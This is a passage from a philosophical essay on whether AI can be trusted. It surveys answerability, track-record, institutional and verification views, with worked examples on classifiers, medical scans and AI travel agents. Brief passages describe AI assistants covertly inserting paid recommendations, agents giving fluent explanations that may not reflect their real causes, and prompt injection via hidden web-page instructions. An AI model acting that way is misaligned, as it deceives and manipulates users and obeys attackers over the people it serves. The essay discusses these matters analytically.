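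Fog could make the gull population appear to decline. Suppose the camera takes 10,000 pictures a year, each with one gull in it, and the classifier finds 95 per cent of the gulls in clear pictures but only 60 per cent in foggy ones. If 10 per cent of the pictures are foggy one year, it counts 9,150 gulls. If 40 per cent are foggy the next year, it counts 8,100. The team would report a decline of about 11 per cent even though the population had not changed.

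### Whether human thinking is any clearer

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, accepts that science needs trust between responsible people, but denies that AI undermines this trust. He points out that much scientific AI is not opaque. Researchers can follow a decision tree or a regression model in full, and with well-structured data these simpler models often predict as well as complex ones. This argument is weaker for photographs, which do not come as a table of meaningful measurements.

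Peters mainly objects to the step from "nobody fully understands it" to "nobody can take responsibility for it". Taking responsibility for a system might require knowing everything relevant that goes on inside it, or it might only require being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Peters thinks the stricter requirement leads to absurdity, because researchers cannot observe most of what goes on in their own heads and so could not take responsibility for their own conclusions. He adds that parents commonly have to answer for damage done by a three-year-old, though they may have no idea why the child did it.

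Peters (2024) quotes from Koskinen's published response in his second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*. She agrees that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for making tools they cannot fully explain. But she holds that they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility", which means vouching for the result because they know how it came about. The example of the child supports her here, because a father who pays for a broken window has not vouched for the truth of anything his son says, but other scientists need someone to vouch for the gull count.

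She also denies that opaque minds and opaque machines are in the same position. A mathematician may not know where an idea came from, but her colleagues can check the proof anyway. Historians do not simply accept a colleague's memory as evidence. In science, a claim needs a public justification separate from the thinking that produced it, and a classifier's output may have none.

Peters answers with the case of a neuroradiologist, a human expert who is more like the machine. When she diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan, she can point to the plaques she saw, describe her training and cite her past accuracy, but she cannot prove that nothing else influenced her. Developers can offer similar evidence about a classifier. They can use explanation software to highlight the parts of an image that seem to have mattered most, then mask those parts to see whether the classifier does worse. Peters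 concedes that no single method of this kind is foolproof, so he wants developers to combine several.

Peters seems to be right on the narrow point about responsibility. The ecologists could discover the fog problem by counting a few hundred foggy pictures by hand, without knowing how the classifier works. But someone would first have to think to check for fog, and scientists have had much less time to learn what causes classifiers to make errors than to learn how tired or biased observers go wrong. This is a difference of degree, and it may shrink as they learn more. Peters suggests that trust and responsibility should also come in degrees, so that AI-based research might deserve somewhat less trust than research done by people alone. His argument still doesn't undermine the central claim of the answerability view, because he wants scientists to trust the developers rather than their models.

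### Treating the scientist and the tool as one agent

Another way to repair the chain is to say that the scientist and her tool form a single "extended" agent, and that the scientist answers for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this if she can monitor the process well enough to respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist using an opaque classifier cannot monitor it that well, because she will catch only the obvious errors.

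Andy Clark drops the monitoring requirement. He argues that people do not supervise their own memory while they use it, so a tool that has become part of someone's mind should not need supervision either. Koskinen has two main answers. The first is that a scientist who uses an ordinary instrument without thinking can stop and explain it if a colleague asks, or find the engineer who can, but with opaque AI there is nobody to ask. The second is that Clark counts a tool as part of the mind only if its user accepts its output more or less automatically, and computer scientists do not treat AI this way. Clark's proposal therefore fits careless users of AI better than careful ones, which makes it an odd basis for trusting results obtained with AI.

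### Language models that explain and apologise

Language models make the view harder to apply because they produce the words people use to answer for their actions. Suppose the traveller's AI agent books her a flight on the wrong date. If she asks why, it will probably give a fluent explanation, apologise and promise to be more careful. But the explanation is another output of the same opaque process, and it may not describe what caused the mistake. Peters notes that people can adjust their later conduct to fit the explanations they have given, whereas with the explanation systems he discusses, developers have to make the corrections. A customer can hold a human travel agent to a promise to check every date twice. Unless the AI agent's developer has arranged for its promise to have some effect, its apology is more like one on a sign taped to a broken lift, which really comes from the building's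 management.

Pepijn Al's comparison with cars is also weaker for chatbots than for YouTube. A chatbot's output depends on what the user types, so a user who tells it that her job depends on the answer may well get a different answer. Al has a different kind of responsiveness in mind, since the friend who keeps a secret treats being counted on as a reason to keep it. But anyone who holds the view can no longer argue simply that trusting a chatbot makes no difference to what it does, and now has to say what kind of difference would count.

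Palermos (2025) has since asked, in *Knowledge from AI*, whether systems such as ChatGPT can transmit knowledge and how responsibility for their outputs should be divided. He uses the philosopher John Greco's idea of "massively shared agency" to challenge the common assumption that AI cannot give testimony because it has no intentions. If that challenge succeeds, a student could learn a fact from ChatGPT in something like the way she learns it from a teacher, but it would not follow that ChatGPT could answer for getting the fact wrong.

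AI is also entering the checks on scientific trust. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, examines automated tools for assessing research, which have attracted interest because peer review is overstretched and some papers now contain science fabricated by AI. She warns that scientists have often taken markers of credibility out of context and used them for purposes they did not suit, and that AI evaluation tools are particularly prone to this. If a journal replaced a reviewer with such a tool, Koskinen's problem would arise again, because the journal could not answer for the tool's assessment, just as a scientist may be unable to answer for the classifier behind her results.

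### What the word does to blame and to distrust

People who hold this view think that calling AI trustworthy does practical harm. Ryan argues partly against Andreas Matthias, who held that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker cannot escape responsibility for a crash by saying the car made its own decision, and he fears that calling machines trustworthy makes such excuses easier. Pepijn Al likewise wants people to direct their trust and blame at developers and the organisations that use the systems, since blaming Google Maps does not change its next route.

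Peters makes almost the same accusation against Koskinen. He says that if nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque system, its developers have an excuse. Both sides want developers to answer for their products, and each thinks the other's way of talking will help developers avoid this. There is little evidence about which side is right. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, cites a finding by Malle and Ullman that people who think AI can be trustworthy are no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. This counts against the idea that calling AI trustworthy confuses people about machines, but it does not show whether they blame the companies less.

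Viehoff worries that a narrow concept of trust also rules out distrust. If trusting a machine is a category mistake, so is distrusting one, and people can only decide not to rely on it. Often they cannot do even that, because their bank or employer has decided for them. Viehoff thinks they need a way to express suspicion and anger about a technology they cannot avoid, and that hearing users' distrust may push designers to do better. He admits that the balance of benefits and harms is partly an empirical matter and hard to predict.

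This objection is weakened by the fact that the customer can still distrust the bank. She can also call its fraud model unreliable and check every decision it makes about her. Calling the model unreliable is less forceful than saying "I don't trust it", because it sounds more like a measurement than a complaint. But if she does not know who built or chose the model, it may be the only thing she can name.

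Some of the dispute is only about words. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen holds that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will come through, as a climber may rely on a rope. On this account, unlike Baier's, Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear. Viehoff thinks the two sides offer rival concepts, since each claims to say what separates trust from reliance. But he finds that neither concept serves people clearly better, as long as everyone knows which one is in use.

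Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that if AI comes to outperform doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have a duty to defer to it. Patients would then depend on something with no goodwill towards them and no obligations, and he thinks their relationship with their doctors would become shallower. Suppose a doctor misses eight cancers in every hundred and a machine misses five. Refusing the machine to preserve that relationship would mean missing three more cancers in every hundred, and Hatherley does not recommend it. He wants medicine to gain the benefits of AI while keeping what is valuable in trust. A patient might get both if her doctor uses the machine and remains answerable for that choice, but the doctor would need good grounds for believing that the machine misses only five.

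## The view that a good track record is enough

Doctors had good grounds for recommending aspirin long before anyone could explain how it worked. Bayer began selling the drug in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Until then, people took aspirin for headaches because it had helped with earlier ones, and it would be strange to call them all unreasonable. Several philosophers think a good track record can justify relying on AI too. On their view, a doctor considering a cancer-detecting machine needs to know how often it has been right, and in what conditions, but doesn't need an explanation of its answers.

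Aspirin's record had a serious gap. In the early 1980s, American studies linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness that damages the brain and liver of children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Waiting for an explanation of how aspirin works before giving it to children would not have revealed the danger. Vane had provided one about ten years earlier, and nobody predicted Reye's syndrome from it. Researchers found the link by checking whether children with the syndrome had taken aspirin more often than similar children without it. Vane's explanation was more useful for understanding a more common problem, stomach bleeding, which aspirin can cause largely because it blocks the production of prostaglandins that protect the stomach lining.

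### Which kinds of trust need an explanation

Many advocates of explainable AI say that nobody can trust a system without an explanation of how it works. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, replies that this claim is plausible only for kinds of trust that do not suit AI. He distinguishes seven notions of trust and classes each as moderate or strong.

Baron's argument starts with plain reliance, as he explains in the Philosopher's Zone episode *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview about the paper. A doctor can compare a diagnostic program's answers with the diseases that patients turn out to have, and repeat the comparison for patients in Australia, America and Europe, without looking inside the program. Baron adds that it would not matter if no one could explain the program even in principle. He imagines an alien device, found in a field, that suggests recipes.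 If the finder keeps liking the dishes it suggests, she can reasonably rely on it.

The same evidence supports the moderate kinds of trust. One is an unquestioning attitude, which Baron describes as relying on something without constantly wondering whether one should. People can adopt this attitude for the practical reason that endless questioning gets in the way of using a thing, and a good record makes doing so reasonable. Another is giving a system discretionary authority, as a client gives a lawyer power of attorney, and expecting it to perform as its makers have said it will.

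On the strong notions of trust, the trusted party must act out of goodwill or moral commitment. Baron thinks this kind of trust requires an explanation, because someone who trusts a friend to look after her cat out of goodwill needs to understand why the friend does it. But he also thinks it is a mistake to trust today's AI in this way, since it has no mind capable of goodwill. On his view, then, explanation is necessary only for a kind of trust that people shouldn't place in today's AI.

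The alien device supports a stronger claim than aspirin does. People who took aspirin in 1930 could assume that it worked by some chemical process that scientists might one day discover, but perhaps no one will ever understand the device. Recipes are an easy case, though, because a bad one does little harm. If the device prescribed heart medicine, it would need a far better record to meet Coleman's condition. Baron wants enough use to support an inference about future performance, and accuracy across varied cases as well as on average. It is hard to determine how much testing that takes.

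Baron may even concede too much about the strong notions. People understand a friend's motives without knowing anything about her neurons. Software that highlights the part of an image that influenced a classifier would not reveal a motive even if AI had one, so it would not supply what the strong notions require.

Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that people cannot appropriately trust unexplainable systems because those systems are opaque, whereas Baron thinks people can, given a sound inductive basis. Robertson sides with Baron and argues that his case is stronger than Fan allows.

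Past success provides a "sound" inductive basis only if future cases resemble past ones in the ways that matter. An explanation can help to identify those ways, which is a good reason to want one. But if trustworthiness is a quality of the system itself, it is harder to see why lacking an explanation would make it untrustworthy. Aspirin tablets did not change when Vane published his results. A defender of Fan's conclusion could reply that aspirin was always explainable in principle, even before anyone had the explanation. But then opacity would disqualify an AI model only if nobody could ever explain it, which is difficult to establish.

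Explanations also have limits. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through a network of knowledge and finds that it can fail even when the explainer knows everything relevant, communicates perfectly and has the same interests as the listener. More knowledgeable explainers may even find it harder. The result is theoretical, but it fits the common experience of listening to an expert who cannot put things simply. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) adds that explanations do not help people who have no reason to trust them. Someone has to test whether software that explains a classifier is right, so relying on explanations still partly means relying on track records.

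### Evidence from outside the system

In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek develop the appeal to track records into a theory of when people may believe a computer's results. They wrote about scientific simulations but thought much of the argument would extend to other uses of computers.

They begin with two ways a person can fail to know the steps behind a result. She may have no access to the steps, because the computer generates and discards them too fast, or she may have access but not enough time to check them all. Someone who knows the hardware well could justify every step of a program that only prints "hello world", but larger programs soon exceed anyone's capacity. A program with 80 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁸⁰ possible paths, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need about 38 million years to test them all.

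If justification required checking every step, scientists could hardly ever be justified in believing a simulation. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting process reliabilism, a theory associated with Alvin Goldman. It holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A woman with good eyesight may believe that there is a bus in front of her even if she knows nothing about the retina. Under their version, computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. Researchers cannot establish that reliability by inspecting the process, so they need evidence from outside it. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

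Suppose a skin clinic is considering an image classifier that sorts photographs of moles into suspicious and harmless. In engineering, verification means checking that the software does what its designers specified, for example that it does not crop the edge off a photograph. To validate the classifier, the clinic would compare its classifications with biopsy results from patients whose photographs the developer did not use in training.

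Robustness analysis means changing conditions that should not affect the result. The clinic could photograph the same moles with a different camera and in different light, or remove the ruler that doctors often lay beside moles that worry them. If removing the ruler changes the classifier's label from "suspicious" to "harmless", the classifier has partly been detecting the doctors' suspicions. The history of use should include clinics that gave up on the classifier, which a developer's list of satisfied customers will leave out. A dermatologist would also notice that patients seldom have biopsies of moles that look harmless. If the clinic takes biopsies only of moles that the classifier labels suspicious, the cancers it misses may not appear in its record for years.

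Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) has since developed the theory for algorithms in general. Durán and Pozzi's newer indicators for AI are a system's technical robustness, its fit with accepted computer-based scientific practice, and the social processes by which scientists form their beliefs. These indicators make it clearer that a patient who relies on a track record also relies on the people who compiled it.

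Koskinen objects that reliance on opaque AI is "blind", but the word hardly seems to fit reliance on AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, its developers had to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and for most of the proteins the program came close to the laboratory results. Biologists therefore had good evidence that it was accurate, even though they could not follow how it reached a prediction. They did have to rely on the organisers to keep the answers secret and score the entries fairly.

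A better objection is that testers vary only the conditions they think of. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* considers whether reliability should be enough and argues that trustworthiness and explanation are closely connected. It recommends testing explanations of a model's outputs by experiment, as scientists test other explanations. If an explanation suggested that the mole classifier was responding to rulers, the clinic would know to photograph moles without them. Explanations can therefore improve the evidence for reliability, and Baron already accepts that they can help people rely on a system. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman reviews four papers that deny the need for explanation and concludes that responsible AI may still require it, perhaps for reasons other than trust.

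### Ropes, search engines and footbridges

Baron's moderate kinds of trust come largely from two philosophers who think that people can trust objects. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, treats the unquestioning attitude as a general disposition, which comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. Someone who walks along a pavement thinking about dinner trusts the ground. If she has to cross a muddy field full of gopher holes, she tests each step. She still relies on the ground because she has no alternative, but she no longer trusts it.

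Nguyen does not want to replace accounts such as Baier's, and he agrees that objects do not deserve moral criticism. But he thinks it makes sense to say that objects can betray people, because people treat the things they trust as parts of themselves. Someone who uses a search engine without thinking relies on it in her reasoning almost as she relies on her own memory. If it misleads her, she may feel as she would if her memory or her hands failed her.

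Nguyen argues against the idea that such a person really trusts the company behind the search engine. He says that the makers of some technologies no longer fully understand or control them, and that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares less about the manufacturer's intentions than about what has happened to the rope since it was made. An AI model differs from a rope because its developer can replace it overnight and keep the name. Users then extend their unquestioning attitude to the new model, though most of the record that supported that attitude belongs to the old one. Nguyen's account explains how this can happen, but it does not establish when people are right to have that attitude.

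On Nickel's account, trusting a thing also involves believing that one is entitled to rely on it. He argues in *Trust in technological systems* (2013) that trust in artefacts is a plausible idea, and that it helps to explain the obligations of those who design, make and deploy them. A walker may expect a fallen tree to hold her weight without thinking that anyone owes her a safe crossing. On a public footbridge, she can also think that she is entitled to one, and if a plank breaks she has a complaint against whoever maintains the bridge. As Durán and Pozzi describe Nickel's later account of AI, people direct such expectations at the system, but its designers are responsible for meeting them.

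The alien device therefore does not support everything Baron wants. Its record may justify relying on it, even without question, but nobody has promised that it will work, so the finder is not entitled to anything. Trust in Baron's discretionary sense seems to require both a good record and a maker whose promises the user can judge the product against.

### When the patients change

A system's track record supports relying on it only under conditions like those that produced the record. Suppose that at a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of moles were cancerous, the mole classifier found 95 per cent of the cancers and flagged 10 per cent of the harmless moles. Among 10,000 moles, it flagged 1,900 of the 2,000 cancers and 800 of the 8,000 harmless moles, so about 70 per cent of its warnings were correct.

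A village practice now adopts the classifier, but only 1 per cent of the moles there are cancerous. Even if the classifier is as accurate as before on both cancerous and harmless moles, in 10,000 cases it will flag 95 of the 100 cancers and 990 harmless moles. Only about 9 per cent of its warnings will be correct. A village doctor who expects 70 per cent of them to be correct, as at the specialist clinic, will frighten many healthy people.

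Those who think a record is enough can reply that this is an argument for keeping better records. The village practice could have predicted the problem from the clinic's figures, or discovered it by following its own patients for a while. A dermatologist who moves from a hospital to a village must also adjust her judgement. This reply works where people notice that conditions have changed and the first mistakes are tolerable. But the dermatologist knows that she has moved, whereas the classifier only receives another photograph, so someone else has to notice the change. The reply also fails where nobody can safely build up a new record, as with a system for handling an emergency that has never happened.

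### Reliable at what, and for whom

A system can also be reliable without serving the person who depends on it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* describes a hypothetical opaque military system that worked as intended in tests under many conditions. This record is a good reason for a commander to use the system and for the people it may target to fear it.

In the village practice, the classifier makes 995 mistakes in 10,000 cases, so it is right about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the developer adjusts it to flag fewer moles. It now misses 40 cancers and raises 40 false alarms, so it is right 99.2 per cent of the time. An insurer that pays for biopsies might welcome the higher accuracy, but the change leaves another 35 patients with undetected cancer. A program that called every mole harmless would be right 99 per cent of the time.

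One answer is that reliability is always relative to a particular task, so patients should ask how many cancers the classifier misses and ignore its overall accuracy. In work on medical AI, Durán and Karin Jongsma also argued that evidence of reliability can justify a doctor in trusting a system's results, but is not enough by itself to justify what she does with them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of their paper, agrees with them that medical AI should not replace physicians.

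Baron's argument is about what trust requires, so he can consistently hold that people are owed explanations for other reasons. If an AI system helped produce a large debt notice from Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, it would not be a satisfying explanation for an official to say only that the AI had worked it out. The recipient needs an explanation that lets her challenge the decision, and knowing that the system is usually right does not help her show that it was wrong about her. Baron even suggests that society might be morally better off if it insisted on understanding complex systems and accepted some loss of efficiency.

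But interests also affect whether a record remains a good guide. Suppose the traveller's AI agent has found her the cheapest flight on each of fifty trips, and its developer then agrees to take a commission from one airline. The agent made those fifty bookings when the developer earned nothing by steering her to a more expensive flight. They were real evidence, but she cannot tell how well they still predict the agent's bookings without knowing what the developer has agreed to since.

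## The view that trust in AI is trust in the institutions behind it

Schneier raises a doubt like the traveller's about her AI agent when he asks whether a chatbot recommended a hotel because it was the best deal or because the hotel paid the chatbot's maker. He thinks anyone asking whether an AI system can be trusted should ask about the companies that control it and the governments that control those companies. Ryan and Pepijn Al also think trust should be directed at people and organisations, but they mainly ask who can be trusted at all, while Schneier and others who hold the institutional view ask what would make those people and organisations deserve trust.

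### Friends, services and double agents

Schneier made the argument in a talk in 2023 and expanded it in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is trust in someone's character and intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably. A customer in a fast-food restaurant staffed by teenagers doesn't need to judge the teenagers' character. The food is almost certainly safe because the company's procedures govern nearly everything they do. Schneier concedes that the rules behind social trust also embed prejudice and leave little room for individual circumstances.

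People use the word "trust" for both friends and companies, so they sometimes treat a company as a friend. Companies encourage this with mascots and with social media accounts that have personalities. Schneier expects AI to make the confusion worse, because people tend to assume that things are the same inside as they appear on the surface. Hardly anyone mistakes a government department for a person, but a chatbot talks like one, even though it is a technical system run by a company. Schneier calls the conversational style a design choice, since developers could have made chatbots look more like search engines, and he says the companies want users to mistake the service for a friend. He infers this motive from how profitable the mistake is for companies, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a company that chose conversation only for convenience could still exploit the friendship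 its users imagine.

Schneier calls many online services double agents. People use a search engine or a shopping site as if it worked for them, but it also works for its owner, which accepts payment to put some results first. A personal AI assistant would have far more information about its user than a search engine does, including her moods, and it could add a paid recommendation to friendly advice without her noticing.

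In the 2025 version, Schneier gives more space to outside attackers. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. The agent may follow them because it cannot distinguish legitimate data from malicious commands. So even an honest developer can supply an agent that ends up working for an attacker.

### Laws for the companies and models for the public

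Schneier argues that two of his four supports for trust, laws and security technology, produce social trust. He does not expect the market to supply enough of either, because companies earn too much from watching and manipulating their users. Governments made it reasonable to board a plane or buy medicine without worrying, and he wants them to do the same for AI. His proposals include laws requiring companies to disclose when they use AI and how they train it, limits on how far an assistant may spy on or manipulate its user, minimum security standards, and penalties large enough to change behaviour. In 2023 he also proposed giving those who hold people's data a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's best interests, as doctors and lawyers have.

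He insists that these laws should bind the people and companies that control AI, and accuses the European Union of regulating the AI instead. That criticism seems unfair, because the EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk but imposes duties on the organisations that supply and use them.

Schneier also wants universities, non-profit groups or governments to build public models that individuals could run themselves. A model would not count as public merely because a company let people use it for free, a government had licensed it, or anyone could download and modify it. The builders of a public model would answer to voters as well as to the market, and anyone could build on it. He wants these models to compete with corporate AI, not replace it. But he does not say who would pay for them, and political accountability gives little protection to people whom politicians ignore.

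### Who stands behind a bridge

Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes an older arrangement of this kind. Someone who drives over a bridge relies directly on the bridge and indirectly on engineers she never meets. The engineers "stand behind" the bridge, much as a playwright and director take the criticism for a performance although they never appear on stage.

Nickel suggests looking at whom people blame after an accident to find out whom they had trusted. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers, people blamed the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and lost confidence in engineers generally. Cooper had extended a known type of design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing, and he was out of touch with the people on site who could see the structure straining. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa,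 by contrast, much of the distrust fell on companies and government overseers. Nickel attributes this change to states and large firms taking over much of the responsibility for technological risk, so that many more parties now share responsibility for any one machine.

He sees two problems with extending this account to automation. People do not rely on engineers for the particular thing an automated system does, such as picking out a job application, so it is unclear whether they trust the engineers. If they do, trusting an AI system is no different from trusting a bannister. Both points are compatible with the institutional view. A patient can trust a hospital's managers to run it well even though the managers perform no operations. And if AI resembles a bannister in this respect, old ways of holding makers to account may still apply.

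Nickel hypothesizes that a user's trust in an automated system is warranted if two conditions hold. First, she would find the system's reasons relevant to her own interests if she knew them and thought them over. Second, she has some ground for expecting the system to do its job adequately, such as her own experience, her peers' judgement, or its makers' commitment to take her interests into account. That commitment would satisfy only the second condition, so it would not be enough to warrant her trust. Suppose a recruiter uses software that ignores applicants' sex and age to be fair. If she thinks fairness calls for affirmative action, the software fails her even when it works as designed.

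### From the machine to its surroundings

If a system is too opaque for its users to apply Nickel's first condition, they can still look at the arrangements around it. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) proposes to increase trust in AI by making the surrounding sociotechnical system more trustworthy. Von Eschenbach thinks trust requires good reason to believe that the other party is competent and will act on one's behalf. A broker who earns a client a fair return by buying coal shares can still betray her if he knows she is committed to fighting climate change. Von Eschenbach argues that the client needs some insight into how and why the broker acts to judge whether he is trustworthy, and software that explains AI cannot yet give most people similar insight into an AI system.

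Better institutions around an AI model can give people grounds to trust its use, even if nobody can follow the model's calculations. A client can't observe her broker's reasoning directly either, but she can read his investment policy and his statements, and complain to his firm. A hospital or a bank can be just as open about how it chose a model, what it told the model to do and who reviews the results.

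Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, go further and treat trustworthiness as a property of a network that includes designers, producers, regulators and users. On their account, when people say they trust a machine, they are extending to it, by analogy, their trust in the people who made it. Even a machine's reliability depends on who is using it, for what and under what conditions. Caltagirone and colleagues think that saying "the model is reliable" hides the work of the people who made it so, and they want new regulation to address AI's reliability rather than try to increase trust in it. According to a summary of Stilgoe's *What does it mean to trust a technology?*, more trust is not necessarily better, and trust depends partly on whether people see the whole system as beneficial and well governed.

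The network of institutions behind AI can become too large to be useful. *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI* (2025) includes politicians, the media and universities because they influence what the public thinks of AI, and concludes that policymakers must first restore trust in democratic institutions. That may be good advice about public opinion, but a patient who needs a scan this week wants to know which members of the network are responsible for what.

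### Five parties behind one scan

Suppose a man with a persistent cough has a chest scan, and a doctor reads it with the help of software that marks possible tumours. The patient depends on at least five parties.

| Party | What he depends on it for | What it can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Deciding what the result means for him | Whether she looked at the scan herself, how far she relied on the software, what she told him |
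| Hospital | Choosing and supervising the software | Why it bought this product, whether it checked it on its own patients, how long it gives doctors for each scan |
| Vendor | Building and testing the software | How it trained and tested the model, the known error rates, any changes since |
| Regulator | Keeping unsafe products off the market | What evidence it demanded and how it acted on reports of failure |
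| Insurer | Paying for the scan and further tests | What it covers, and whether its rules discourage a second reading |

Software that checks scans for tumours marks nothing on a patient's scan, the doctor agrees, and a year later the patient learns that he had cancer at the time. The vendor had tested the software on older scanners and said so in the manual. The hospital had bought a new scanner without repeating the tests. The doctor had a minute for each scan. The regulator had not required the vendor to report failures on new equipment, and the insurer would not pay for a second reading. Although none of them can explain why the model missed this tumour, each can explain a decision that made the miss more likely or harder to catch.

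Each party may be unable to detect the problem on its own. If the software misses 4 per cent of cancers on the old scanners and 10 per cent on the new one, a hospital that scans 50 people with lung cancer a year should expect five misses instead of two. Even at the old rate, it would have five or more by chance in about one year in twenty, so one such year would be weak evidence of a problem. A vendor that collected reports from 100 such hospitals with the new scanner would see about 500 misses where it expected 200. Patients therefore depend on each party to do its own job, on hospitals to report misses, and on the vendor to act on the reports.

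In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) hold that clinicians have a fiduciary responsibility to their patients that they cannot delegate to AI. But a doctor who has only a minute to read each scan may be unable to fulfil that responsibility, and the hospital is accountable for that.

### When institutions have not earned trust

Many people have good reason to doubt one or more of the five. Amugongo and colleagues argue that experiences of surveillance, discrimination and exclusion can make distrust of AI rational, even when a system complies with every formal principle. They see this distrust as a legitimate response to injustice rather than a failure to be corrected.

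Von Eschenbach discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that several courts and probation offices used to predict whether offenders would commit further crimes. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white ones. Later analyses questioned ProPublica's conclusions about racial bias, but found other serious problems that secrecy had hidden. Von Eschenbach objects that when a company keeps such a program secret, the people the program harms can hardly dispute its results. Such a defendant has reason to distrust the court as well as the program, because the court chose to use it.

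Some people can also have more reason than others to rely on the same institution. Suppose an agency that uses AI to assess benefit claims decides 98 per cent of them correctly. If it is right 99 per cent of the time for nine-tenths of claimants, it is right only 89 per cent of the time for the remaining tenth. Their error rate is eleven times everyone else's, so the agency's average accuracy should not reassure them.

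A defender of the institutional view can fairly reply that they are only claiming where trust belongs, not that the institutions have earned it, but this makes the view much less comforting. Schneier admits that governments already have trouble regulating corporations, and the people most exposed to a bad agency may have the least influence over it. Amugongo and colleagues propose that developers work with communities over the long term, guided by Ubuntu, an African philosophy on which people are persons through their relations with others. In a hospital, this could include publicly displaying a system's failure rate and having a team that acknowledges harm and works to repair it. Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is theoretical and has no measures of success yet. Participation would give people some evidence about how an institution treats them, though a company could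 consult them and then ignore what they said.

### Entrusting oneself without trusting

Schneier expects that people will often have no more choice about AI than residents have about their local police. He describes relying on AI in this way as entrusting oneself to it. The man with the cough may live near only one hospital, which uses the same software to read every scan. Going there doesn't show whether he trusts the software.

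Growing use of AI may not mean growing trust in it. Von Eschenbach cites a 2020 Edelman survey in which trust in technology had fallen in 21 of 26 markets, and fewer than half of respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and several other countries trusted AI. People's use of AI continued to grow despite this.

Institutions can make such dependence less one-sided by letting people refuse, appeal or ask for a human decision. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* recommends investing in recourse for errors and bias in proportion to their risks, and involving a wider range of people in choosing what AI is used for. A right to a second reading would help the patient even if he still distrusted the hospital. It would help him less if the second doctor saw the software's result first, or if he had to pay for it himself.

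### Standing behind behaviour that nobody can predict

The comparison with bridges may also give AI developers too much credit. An engineer can calculate how a bridge will respond to a load, but a developer may not be able to predict what a model will do with an unfamiliar request. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt complain that the same people who call AI trustworthy also describe it as "beyond the control" of its creators once it is sold. A company that cannot control a product well enough to vouch for it should not ask people to trust the product because of the company's reputation.

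But companies take responsibility for many products whose behaviour they cannot predict case by case. Bayer could not have said which customers aspirin would help. A manufacturer can publish failure rates, restrict a product to conditions in which it has been tested, watch for problems, withdraw it and compensate people. Bridges need such restrictions too, as Cooper's bridge shows. A vendor could take responsibility for an AI scan reader in this way by specifying the scanners and the kinds of patients for which its error rates hold.

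This is much harder for a general AI agent. Users can ask it for almost anything, and the web content it encounters changes every day, so nobody can list the conditions in which it has been tested. The developer can cap the agent's spending or require the traveller's approval before it pays, and take responsibility for those limits. Beyond them, a developer that promises to stand behind the agent is mostly promising to deal with the consequences of what it does.

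### What the view requires in practice

If trust in AI is to rest on institutions, people need to be able to find out, before anything goes wrong, who is responsible for each part of a system. The five parties in the patient's case would have to divide the work so that someone is responsible for retesting the software when the scanner changes. If vendors and hospitals regularly blame each other after failures, the arrangement is not working, regardless of which one the courts eventually hold liable.

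Deterrence also has to work on AI companies as it does on pharmacies, so someone independent of the companies must be able to catch their misconduct. For example, the developer in the traveller example should have to disclose its commission. If outsiders learn of failures only when the company chooses to announce them, most of the apparent assurance is just the company's word, however many auditors it employs.

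People affected by an AI system need ways to object that work for those the system treats worst, not just for the average user. Developers have to know their products well enough to say which uses their promises cover, and to stop or limit other uses. If AI systems keep doing serious harm that their developers neither foresaw nor could quickly stop, good laws and honest companies will not be enough to make relying on those systems reasonable.

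## The view that checking should replace trust

Many computer security engineers would rather not depend so much on good laws and honest companies. In their field, a "trusted" component is one whose failure would break the security of the whole system, so a good design has few of them. These engineers prefer verification, which means checking a claim about a system without relying on the word of whoever makes the claim. If the checks leave the other party little room to cheat, users have what Yamagishi and Yamagishi call assurance, and need little trust.

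Checks are attractive because they work on strangers and on people who have behaved well only because it suited them, and nobody has to guess at motives. A claimant whom an agency treats badly can run the same check as everyone else. Engineers have taken the idea furthest with software, largely because files are easy to check. An inspector who tests milk uses up the sample and learns only about that sample, but anyone can compare two copies of a program bit by bit, with almost no effort, to see whether they are identical.

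### What a browser checks

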